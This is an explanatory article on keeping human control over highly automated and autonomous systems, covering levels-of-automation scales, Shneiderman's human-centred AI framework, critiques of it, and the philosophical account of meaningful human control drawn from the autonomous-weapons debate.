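# Human-Centred AI and Human Computation as Ways of Keeping Human Control over Highly Autonomous Systems

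## What do automation, autonomy and human control mean?

Human control over a machine is people's ability to set its goals and limits, understand what it does, and change or stop it in time. The subject began as a practical problem for engineers putting computers into aircraft, factories and undersea vehicles. It now extends to AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal through many steps, sometimes for hours without a person's approval.

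Three approaches are meant to keep people in control. Human-centred AI (HCAI) means designing AI to increase what people can do while they stay in control and responsible. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that good design can give people a high degree of control over a highly automated system. In human computation, people perform the steps of a computation that machines do badly or cannot do, such as judging what a blurred photograph shows. The idea is that people keep control because the system cannot finish its work without them. AI for social good covers projects that their makers choose and judge by the benefit to people or the environment. Here the question of control is who decides, at the start, what a system is for.

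### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps towards a goal without a person's approval. The difference matters for control, but people, including specialists, often use the two words as synonyms. Even Shneiderman, whose argument depends on separating human control from automation, writes them together as "automation/autonomy".

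A household thermostat has plenty of automation and almost no autonomy. Once someone sets it to 20 degrees, it compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule. An AI agent has more autonomy if a traveller asks it to get her to a conference in Lisbon by Monday evening for less than €600 and leaves it to decide how. The agent chooses which sites to search, whether a cheap flight with a change is better than a more expensive direct one, and whether to book the hotel first. It also automates work, since the traveller would otherwise do the searching and form-filling herself. She can give it more or less freedom to make these choices. If she set the same agent to ask before every step, it would do nearly as much of the work with far less autonomy.

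*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy", self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is the ability to operate without outside help, as a Roomba robot does when it vacuums a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and the Mars rover had little of it because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. Self-directedness matters most for human control, since even a very capable machine may do only what someone tells it to.

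They also argue that autonomy is a relation between a machine and a task, not a property of the machine alone. The vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless-car competition run by a US military research agency, were built to find their own way around a course, but they could not go to the shop and come back with groceries. If the task is narrow enough, almost any machine counts as fully autonomous, even a thermostat. Calling a system "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless one knows the task.

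### Ten levels on one scale

The best-known scale of automation came from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. According to Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank thought a completely autonomous solution unlikely because neither the devices nor the understanding to build them existed, so they looked for a way to get some of the benefits early. A person would allocate tasks to the machine and then monitor it, which they called supervisory control, and a set of levels would describe how much the machine took on.

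The scale divides automation into ten levels. At level 1 the computer "offers no assistance". It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4, but the person still decides. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion "if the human approves". At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

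Most people know this short wording, a later condensation, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper's own contribution was to divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can pick a level of automation for each stage. In the Lisbon case, the stages would be collecting the fares, ranking them, choosing one and paying for it. The traveller might hand over the collecting and ranking entirely but keep the choice and the payment for herself, and no single level describes that arrangement. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Once the agent compares the fares, the traveller has to check a comparison she did not make, which takes different knowledge from making it herself.

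The original 1978 table was more detailed than the list that replaced it, and narrower in scope. Johnson and colleagues describe a three-page table with separate columns for what the person does and what the computer does, with arrows between them. For example, the person requests options and the computer gets them, or the person approves an action and the computer starts it. The condensed list keeps only the computer's side. The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step" rather than a machine's entire operation.

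On a single scale from full human control to a machine that decides and acts alone, any move towards automation is an equal move away from human control, so no point on the scale can represent a system with a great deal of both. This follows from how the scale is drawn, not from measurements of real systems. Shneiderman proposes drawing automation and control as two separate axes instead.

A thermostat switches on the heating without asking, so judged by that step alone, it belongs at level 7 or above. Yet Shneiderman uses it as an example of automation that gives people better control. Residents can see the temperature and the setting, change the setting, and hear the heating come on in response. They no longer switch the heating on themselves, but they still control the temperature, which is what they care about.

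A higher level also does not reliably mean that people have less power. Johnson and colleagues describe a computer that filters the options for a person who has no other way of knowing what they were. An agent at level 3 that shows the traveller three flights out of two hundred may steer her more than an agent at level 6 that tells her its choice, lists what it rejected and gives her an hour to object.

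The scale still spread. The US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted the same one-line pattern in its six levels for self-driving cars, which run from no automation to full autonomy, and Shneiderman concedes that he had repeated the line in his own writing. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues suggest this surprised him because researchers had stretched a description of one decision to cover all the activity of whole teams of people and machines. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports other critics' complaint that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

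The levels are still worth keeping despite these problems, because they describe well who does what in a single decision. But they are a poor measure of how much control people have over a whole system, and most of the problems seem to come from using them to measure that.

### In the loop and on the loop

One decision can illustrate two common terms for the human role. Suppose the booking agent has found a non-refundable flight to Lisbon for €240.

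With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The agent shows the traveller the price, times and cancellation terms, and pays only if she approves. If she is asleep, the fare may go up or the seats may sell out, but no money leaves her account. This corresponds to level 5.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. At level 6, the agent tells the traveller that it will buy the ticket in ten minutes, and it does so unless she objects. If she is asleep and misses the notice, the purchase goes ahead. At level 7, the agent buys the ticket at once and reports afterwards. She is still on the loop as long as she can step in before the next purchase.

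The flight and the information on the screen are the same in both versions, but the result differs when nobody answers. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, made much the same distinction in the 1990s. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, summarises a 1995 scheme by Endsley and Kiris with five modes, from no automation through decision support to full automation. The two modes between decision support and full automation are "consensual" AI, where the system decides and acts with the person's agreement, and "monitored" AI, where the person can only veto.

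Being in the loop is often the safer position, but approval can be a formality. In *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a University of York post, the safety engineer John McDermid argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. He adds that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system. A judge who receives a computer's recommendation on a prison sentence can consult case law, but someone whose only source is the system may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". Similarly, the traveller's approval adds little unless she can look up the fare on the airline's own site.

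A person on the loop has a different problem, because most of the time nothing needs doing. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Skills fade in such jobs. McDermid notes this of highly automated driving, where drivers may perform badly in a rarely needed manoeuvre that they once practised daily.

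Designers can give people different roles for different tasks within one system. Pilots and air traffic controllers have argued for years about whether operators should stay in the loop or become supervisors of automation, but according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the choice is not binary. The traveller could require the agent to get her approval for any payment but only watch while it picks her seat.

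### Goals, limits, actions and stopping

The loop terms and the ten levels concern only single actions. An agent that works for hours may take far more actions than anyone could approve one by one. But people can also control a machine's goals, its limits and when it stops, and it helps to consider each of these separately, along with control over single actions.

Control over goals is the power to decide what the system is for and what counts as success. The traveller exercises it when she asks the agent to get her to Lisbon by Monday. But if the company behind the agent has tuned it to favour hotels that pay a commission, she shares that control with the company and may not know it.

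Control over limits is the power to decide what the system may not do, whatever its goal. For example, the agent may not spend more than €600 or send her passport number to a site she has never used. Because people set limits in advance, software can enforce them while everyone is asleep, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

Control over single actions means approving or vetoing them, as described above. It is the most direct form of control and requires the most human attention.

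Control over stopping is the ability to halt the system in time and leave matters in an acceptable state. The University of York post distinguishes systems that people can turn off at once from systems that must keep running until they reach a "minimum risk state". A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. If a booking agent is halted after booking a flight but before booking a hotel, the traveller has a ticket but no room. A limit set beforehand can also trigger a stop without waiting for a person, as when computerised stock markets suspend trading in a share whose value leaves a defined range. One level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but Johnson and colleagues point out that the accompanying functions do not include a stop.

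People can have one of these forms of control without the others. The owner of a thermostat sets its goal and can turn it off, the manufacturer has set most of its limits, and nobody approves its individual actions. An airbag is a harder case because, as Shneiderman observes, it must inflate too quickly for a person to intervene. Its safety therefore depends on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use. McDermid reaches a similar view of all systems that nobody can override in time. People still control them by deciding whether to put them into operation, but that decision requires much stronger evidence beforehand that the system is safe. Giving up control over individual actions can therefore be reasonable if control over limits and stopping is good enough to replace it, which has to be established for each system.

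All four depend on understanding what the system does. In *Automation*, a short essay on the future of the field, Sheridan divides human supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. People set goals and limits when they plan and program, and they change an action or stop the machine when they intervene. Monitoring and diagnosing change nothing by themselves, but without them the traveller with a working stop button can't tell when to press it. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" also require that the system respond to human reasons and that some person can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

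## What does human-centred AI promise?

The promise of human-centred AI is that people can hand most of a job to a machine and still control the result. Shneiderman makes the fullest case that this is possible, and it is why he wants to replace the single scale with two axes. He describes systems that achieve it as reliable, safe and trustworthy.

For about fifty years, some computer scientists have tried to build intelligent machines, while others have tried to use machines to make people more capable, an aim known as intelligence augmentation. Shneiderman also wants to end the argument between these two groups. He thinks designers can do both by putting AI algorithms behind an interface that leaves people in charge.

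### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman's diagram plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, which gives four quadrants. The bottom-left quadrant, where both are low, contains simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, but also land mines, so a device with little automation is not necessarily harmless.

The top left combines high human control with little automation, as in riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking and playing with children. People do these things partly for the satisfaction of getting better at them, which they would lose if a machine took over.

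Shneiderman places the tasks he leaves to the machine at the bottom right. Airbags, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and anti-lock brakes have to act before a person could. A car's automatic gearbox belongs here too, but because its task is well understood and predictable. He therefore does not believe that more human control is always better.

Shneiderman's usual goal is the top-right quadrant, where human control and automation are both high, and a phone camera is one of his best examples. The camera sets the aperture and focus, corrects for shaking hands and adjusts to a wide range of light. The user sees a preview, frames the picture, zooms, and decides when to press the button. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person's face on the screen. Shneiderman also wants complex and poorly understood tasks to end up in this quadrant, but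 he describes those as still at the frontier of research.

### Too much automation and too much human control

Two regions of the diagram are danger zones. One, at the far right, is excessive automation. Shneiderman's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. According to Shneiderman, MCAS depended on a single sensor, and its designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training in how to switch to manual override.

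"Excessive automation" describes what went wrong only loosely. Relying on one sensor was an engineering fault that could be as dangerous in a less automated machine. It was the gaps in the manual and training that weakened the pilots' control, because an override is of little use to someone who does not know what needs overriding. A second sensor, an entry in the manual and some training would have addressed these faults without removing any automation. In that respect, the case supports his view that control and automation are separate matters.

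Shneiderman's other case is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board warned in its report against adding automation "because we can". He adds that the name "Autopilot" suggests more ability than the system has, and that the design let drivers ignore warnings to watch the road. *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, presents disasters like these as the reason he gave up the single scale.

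Excessive human control is the opposite danger, in which a machine lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman regards most such mistakes as failures of design and recommends interlocks, which block an action in dangerous conditions. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol. Train control systems stop drivers from taking curves too fast, and jet engines cannot go into reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Interlocks are a form of control over limits, but the limits bind the user and somebody else sets them. Shneiderman admits that bad interlocks are annoying, such as those in cars that lock their doors too often.

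### Pain relief in four designs

Shneiderman illustrates all four quadrants with patient-controlled analgesia, which lets people who have had surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice choose how much pain medicine they receive and how often.

The simplest alternative is a morphine drip that regularly delivers a fixed amount. It has little automation and gives the patient little control. A more automated machine would choose the doses itself, using the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from sensors on the body. This design belongs at the bottom right. Its weakness is that the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.

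In the top-left design, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. To prevent overdoses, an interlock blocks another dose for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours.

The top-right design keeps the trigger, but sensors and machine learning set the dose to suit the patient and the disease, and prevent an overdose. Patients can find out how the device works and why it limits the medicine. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these devices, deals with power cuts and other failures, reviews the audit trails (records of what each device did) and collects data to improve the next version.

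Trigger devices already exist, and Shneiderman cites evidence that they are safe and effective when hospitals manage them well. The fourth design is a proposal, and he reports no trial of it.

It is also unclear whether the fourth design gives the patient more control than the third. In the third, the patient uses a simple trigger and largely decides the dose, within the caps. In the fourth, which is more automated, the patient asks for relief and the machine sets the dose. The patient gains some understanding, and hospital staff gain the power to monitor the pumps and step in. Human control may well be higher overall, but only if it includes the staff's control as well as the patient's. The diagram has a single axis for both, so it cannot show control passing from one person to another.

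### Interfaces and the organisations behind them

To reach the top right, Shneiderman offers six rules for interfaces. He calls them the Prometheus Principles, after the god in Greek myth who gave people fire. His elevator and camera examples illustrate all of them:

- Consistent interfaces let users form, express and revise what they want. Elevator passengers choose a direction outside and a floor inside, both by pressing a button.
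- A continuous display shows the objects and actions that matter. The camera's picture updates smoothly as the user moves.
- Actions are rapid, incremental and reversible. A user who zooms in too far can zoom out again.
- Feedback acknowledges each action. The elevator button lights up.
- Progress indicators show how things stand. The display counts the floors.
- Completion reports confirm that the job is done. A tone sounds and the doors open.

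Most of these rules help people notice a mistake while it is still easy to correct. Shneiderman accepts that applying them involves trade-offs and that designers need to test the results.

A clear display can't fix a faulty sensor or stop a company from hiding its accidents, so he also sets conditions for the organisations involved. Sound technical practice makes a system reliable. Engineers keep audit trails, like aircraft flight recorders, and run accepted benchmark tests. They use design strategies that build confidence among the people affected, and they keep checking the data for errors and bias as circumstances change. Google Flu Trends, which tried to predict flu outbreaks, shows why those checks have to continue. It did well at first, but its programmers had not foreseen changes in search algorithms and users' behaviour, and Google later withdrew it.

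Safety comes from the culture that managers create. Leaders commit to safety and invite staff to report problems. Internal boards review failures and near misses, and the company publishes reports of its failures so that others can discuss them.

Independent oversight makes a system trustworthy. Regulators, professional bodies, certification organisations, auditors and insurers can provide it. Shneiderman prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it. In a later paper, Shneiderman turned these conditions into fifteen recommendations for software teams, managers and outside overseers.

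The 737 MAX shows the limits of the last condition, because the US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the regulators he lists, had certified the aircraft. Outside review can fail, and its success depends a good deal on how independent the reviewers are and what the manufacturer tells them. These conditions still matter, especially for airbags and pacemakers, where nobody can intervene in time and the conditions provide nearly all the human control.

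### Tools or teammates

Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates, collaborators or partners. The people he disagrees with include Johnson and his colleagues, who also criticised the ten levels but wanted people and machines to work as interdependent partners. Shneiderman replies that computers should support human activity, and that designers who stop thinking of them as partners will make better use of what computers do unusually well. He also wants it to be clear that people are responsible for the outcome.

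Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI*, which Oxford University Press published in 2022, develops this into four pairs of design metaphors. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, notes that he plainly prefers one of each pair:

| Metaphor he resists | Metaphor he prefers | What the preferred design does |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | Extends what a user can do |
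| Teammate | Tele-bot | Acts at a distance under a person's direction |
| Assured autonomy | Control centre | Lets people supervise automation and trace its errors |
| Social robot | Active appliance | Does a household or everyday job without imitating a person |

The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) illustrates the last pair with the cash machine, which looks nothing like a bank teller and does the job very efficiently.

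The human-factors researcher Wei Xu takes a middle position. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) describes AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator because, unlike older tools, AI systems can adapt and act on their own initiative. But he requires people to keep the leading role and the final authority, and he considers the worry that talk of "teaming" could weaken oversight a valid one. On his reading, Shneiderman could also accept the teammate metaphor if people kept the final say.

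The remaining dispute is much smaller than the vocabulary suggests, and is over whether the teammate metaphor changes what designers build. Shneiderman expects designers who imagine a teammate to copy human qualities when users would be better served by controls they can understand and predict. This is plausible, and someone could test it by giving two groups of designers the same brief with different metaphors and comparing the controls they provide. Some people adopt his axes without his vocabulary. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which proposes a framework for training schoolteachers, notes his resistance to "teammate" but still names one of its main elements "Human–AI Collaboration".

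### From products to whole organisations

Work on human-centred AI has since spread well beyond the design of single products. Xu cites Capel and Brereton's review of more than 250 studies, which found four main themes: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, ethical AI, and human-AI teaming. The term therefore covers even human-AI teaming, which Shneiderman opposes.

Xu's first framework, from 2019, was a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics, with good designs in the area where all three overlap. With Gao, he later proposed a hierarchy that covers individual systems, organisations, networks of connected systems, and society. The idea is that a system can work well at one level and still fail at another. Shneiderman's pain pump, for example, could have an excellent display and still be unsafe in a hospital with nobody to staff the control centre. *Human-Centered Human-AI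 Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) applies the same outlook to research on how people and AI interact, and sets out methods and a process for interdisciplinary teams.

The most practical of these proposals is a maturity model, a set of stages that an organisation can use to judge its progress. Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, argue that organisations have had principles but little guidance on how to apply them. Xu summarises the model's five levels. At level 1, human-centred practice depends on the efforts of individuals. At level 2, the organisation applies some basic guidelines, usually because of outside pressure. At level 3, it makes the practices standard across projects. At level 4, it measures what it does through fairness audits, usability figures and an incident-reporting system. At level 5, the practices are part of its culture and strategy,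 and it keeps improving them.

Winby and Xu also recommend "deliberations", structured discussions in which users and other affected people weigh the options before and during a system's design. They intend these partly to keep the system under human control. Deliberations give people more control over a system's goals than a better interface does, because the users of a finished product can only choose among the goals its designers allowed for.

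But a maturity level describes an organisation's procedures and is little evidence of whether a particular person can stop a particular system. A company could hold every meeting and audit in the model and still sell a product that acts too fast for its users to stop it. One of the paper's principles is to hold people, such as operators, accountable for what AI does, which is fair only if they had enough control to prevent it. Xu concedes that principles are still difficult to turn into technical requirements, and that many principles overlap or conflict.

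### Are the two axes independent?

*Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, both describe control and automation as independent dimensions. The review credits Shneiderman with showing that the choice between them is false. Shneiderman himself often claims only that high levels of both are possible, which a single example, such as a good phone camera, is enough to prove. Independence is the stronger claim that adding automation need not make human control harder to keep. A collection of successful products cannot establish this, because it leaves out the products in which control was lost.

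Shneiderman's account of the car describes such a loss. He rates the cars of 1980 as having modest automation and high human control, and the self-driving cars of 2020 as having high automation and inadequate human control. He hopes the cars of 2040 will have high levels of both. Part of the control would come from regional centres supervising thousands of cars, much as air traffic controllers supervise planes, while drivers would have less to do. On the diagram, this counts as more human control even if the person in the car has less, as with the pain pump.

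HFES describes the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. If that is right, more automation reduces human control beyond some point. Shneiderman's danger zones suggest the same, since he warns designers against both excessive automation and excessive human control.

The claim is easier to judge if control over goals, limits, single actions and stopping are considered separately. This is how they divide in some of his examples:

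| Example | Goals | Limits | Single actions | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Passenger picks the floor | Built in by the maker | Mostly the machine's | Firefighters can override it |
| Phone camera | User frames the picture and picks a mode | Mostly the maker's | User takes the picture, camera adjusts it | User can decide not to take it |
| Dishwasher | User picks the settings | Built in by the maker | The machine's | User can stop it to add a plate |
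| Top-right pain pump | Patient asks for relief | Dose caps prevent an overdose | Patient asks, machine picks the dose | Patient can stop asking, staff handle failures |
| Airbag | The maker's | The maker's | The machine's | Nobody can stop it in time |
| 737 MAX's MCAS | The maker's | The maker's | The software's | Pilots could override it but had no training |

In the successful consumer products, users control the goals and can usually stop or correct the machine. They give up control over many single actions, and they never had much control over the limits. So "high human control" in these cases mostly means control over goals and stopping. More automation still means less control over single actions, almost by definition, because nobody approves the steps a machine takes without asking. Shneiderman's insight is that people often don't mind this loss as long as they keep the other kinds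 of control.

The elevators and cameras that Shneiderman uses as examples do narrow jobs and show the result within seconds, and most mistakes do little harm. A passenger who presses the wrong button rides to another floor, and a photographer takes the picture again. He recognises that mistakes in other systems can be more serious. Automated trading has caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, although good records often let market managers repair the damage. Cars, aircraft and medical devices may do harm that nobody can reverse. An AI agent that works for hours may have a broad task, produce results late and take some actions that it cannot undo, so the examples give little reason for confidence about agents.

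There is also no agreed way to place a system on the diagram. Shneiderman uses spell checkers as an example of automation that preserves the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* puts a word processor with a spell checker in the quadrant with low control. Shneiderman lists the elevator among his successes at the top right, but he also says that standardised settings such as elevator shafts allow greater computer control, which sounds more like the bottom right. He calls for research into objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks. Until those exist, the claim that the axes are independent is very hard to test, because two people can disagree about where the same product belongs. Shneiderman wrote that others would challenge and refine his ideas and validate them through research.

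### Critics and replies

Each of the five parts of Shneiderman's book includes a "skeptic's corner", where he addresses likely objections. One obvious objection is that as machines improve, people will have less reason to keep control of them. *Summary and Skeptic's Corner* (2022), the first of these chapters, predicts that designers will mostly continue to build supertools, which give people more control over increasingly advanced automation. This depends on what designers choose to build, and some companies selling AI agents have chosen to build other things. The chapter also acknowledges that automation disrupts people's working lives, and calls for substantial efforts to improve workers' welfare and reduce inequality.

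The Next Web reports two arguments for leaving controls out: people make many mistakes, and few users will ever learn the controls. Shneiderman answers that a better interface can deal with both problems, and that experience shows controls for activating, operating and overriding a system can make it safer. His interlocks are a reasonable answer to the first argument. His answer to the second is weaker for systems that users rarely need to correct, where even a well-designed override may go unused for years. He told TechTalks, which first published the article, that combining human control with automation was "the current grand challenge", especially in transport and medicine. The book is thus optimistic about what designers could achieve, but much of this has yet to be demonstrated in areas where failures can kill people.

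Andrada raises a more philosophical objection in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. She agrees that good interfaces matter, but denies that getting more done always makes people more capable. A driver with satellite navigation may reach more places while becoming worse at finding the way. In such cases, she argues, people may have handed over an ability and lost some freedom of action. This is a problem for Shneiderman, who lists both higher performance and greater human mastery among the benefits of his approach, because people can perform better with a tool while losing mastery.

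Andrada also doubts that self-reliance and autonomy are equally important in every culture, and she thinks the book says too little about AI's effects on the environment. She reports that it responds to the charge that the AI industry exploits nature, workers and users by saying that "more positive outcomes are possible", which is true but does not explain how to bring them about. *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of responses in Issues in Science and Technology to one of his articles, is more favourable, though one group of respondents wants to replace "humans first" with "human values first" and to involve affected communities from the beginning. They think designers should decide whose purposes a system serves before they consider the technology.

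*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter definition of human-centred AI, arguing that the term lacks a clear one. Among other things, people must always be able to intervene, so an AI agent must be able to detect that someone wants to interrupt it. This rule would exclude most of the bottom right of Shneiderman's diagram. Shneiderman's exception seems right for an airbag, because nobody could react in time to intervene. But the stricter rule is useful for slower systems, where a designer might otherwise claim that there was no time for a person to step in.

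Shneiderman concedes that people still lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and that they find it hard to stay alert when they seldom have to act. Over time, both problems could make his two axes, automation and human control, less independent. A system that gives its users real control in the first year may give them less in the fifth, even if the system has not changed, because they have had so little practice at taking over.

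## What makes human control meaningful?

An override may give people only nominal control if nobody has practised using it. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for a stronger kind of control, in which the system responds to human reasons and some person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Campaigners coined the term when discussing weapons, and diplomats adopted it. Philosophers later developed an account of what it might mean, in which a machine can be under human control even if nobody approves its individual actions.

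### Where the term came from

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone whose remote operator chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The principle was that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally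 responsible for them.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the three worries behind calls for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The weapons may be unable to tell civilians from fighters, or to judge whether an attack would do disproportionate harm. Some people, including the Holy See, think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who lives and dies, however well it does so. And if a weapon kills someone unlawfully, there may be nobody a court could fairly convict, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

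Governments began using the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had properly defined it. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under such control, and Croatia was open to banning weapons that operate without it. But engineers and lawmakers had no detailed theory of what meaningful human control requires, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper to supply one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper became so influential that people sometimes credit them with the term "meaningful human control" as well. Liu and Xu's introduction says the two philosophers introduced the concept, although a later section of the same chapter traces the term to Article 36. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) also places the term's origin in the political and legal debate on weapons. The term was about five years old when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven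 published their account of it.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like McDermid, think that people in the loop may lack the knowledge or ability to control anything. To work out what real control would take, they turn to the philosophy of free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has a cause, as long as they have "guidance control", which has two parts.

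First, the process behind a decision must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would detect it and lead to a different action in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic lacks this kind of control if she sees an injured stranger in the street and knows she ought to help, but cannot make herself go outside.

Second, the process must be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. But someone who was brainwashed into a decision has a good reason to disown it.

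Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea from a single human mind to people who act through machines. When a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the weapon is part of the process that leads to the attack, so the whole process has to meet both requirements, which they rename tracking and tracing. A system that fails either one is not under meaningful human control.

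### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and facts. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, as a thermometer reading tracks the temperature. To track reasons and facts in this way, a weapon must detect children at the target if they are there, report none if they are not, and act on that information as the people responsible for it would want.

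Good results are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, but nobody could have discovered this from its score on similar photographs.

Tracing means that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that people may justly blame her for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who is in no state to make decisions when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let her do her duty. If they stop her from doing it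 through no fault of hers, responsibility moves back to the people who designed, built or inspected them. Designers in turn have to make such checks feasible.

One person has to understand both the weapon's weaknesses and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. This creates a responsibility gap even though nobody means any harm.

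### A driverless car hits a pedestrian

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a man crossing a wide road at night, away from any marked crossing. Whether the taxi was under meaningful human control depends on what it would have done in other circumstances and what the people who designed and operated it understood, not on the collision alone.

Suppose first that the car's software had learned to recognise pedestrians mainly by the painted crossings around them, as the classifier recognised wolves by the snow. It would have stopped for the same man at a crossing. But the reason not to run people over applies wherever they walk, and the car does not respond to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition. The company's head of safety had read the test results, expected an accident sooner or later and knew that people would rightly blame her for it, but released the car anyway. The car meets the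 tracing condition because she understood both the car and her own responsibility.

Suppose instead that the car recognises people well everywhere and brakes in time in all but a tiny share of cases, of which this was one. If that share is small enough, the car passes tracking. The supplier's engineers know about the rare failure but assume that the taxi firm decides where it is safe to drive. The firm's manager accepts responsibility for the cars but believes that they never miss a pedestrian. The car therefore fails tracing. A better camera would not fix this, but giving the manager the failure data might.

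Whether the badly trained car meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, because it gives her an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets the condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, the car would meet it if the relevant reasons were those of a head of safety who preferred an early launch to a safe one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result for cars by saying that the vehicle should follow the traffic rules that society has set through its public authorities. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement about cars that someone has to add to the tracking condition. They accept this, and say that people who agree on the condition may still disagree on whether a system meets it.

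### Control without approving every act

On this account, a person can control a machine from far away and long before it acts. The reasons the machine tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators rather than its operator's.

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that a person must decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to use the weapon, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that distance in time and space does not remove control, but they doubt that the existing procedures are enough. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch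 it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require her to make these judgements even if she is unable to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also thought that the robots of 2018 could not distinguish between people well enough to start attacks unsupervised on an open battlefield.

High autonomy is therefore compatible with human control in principle, though a particular autonomous system may well fail the conditions. This gives some theoretical support to Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can both be high. People can also keep control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a car that handles cyclists and pedestrians poorly could still be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane where it never met them.

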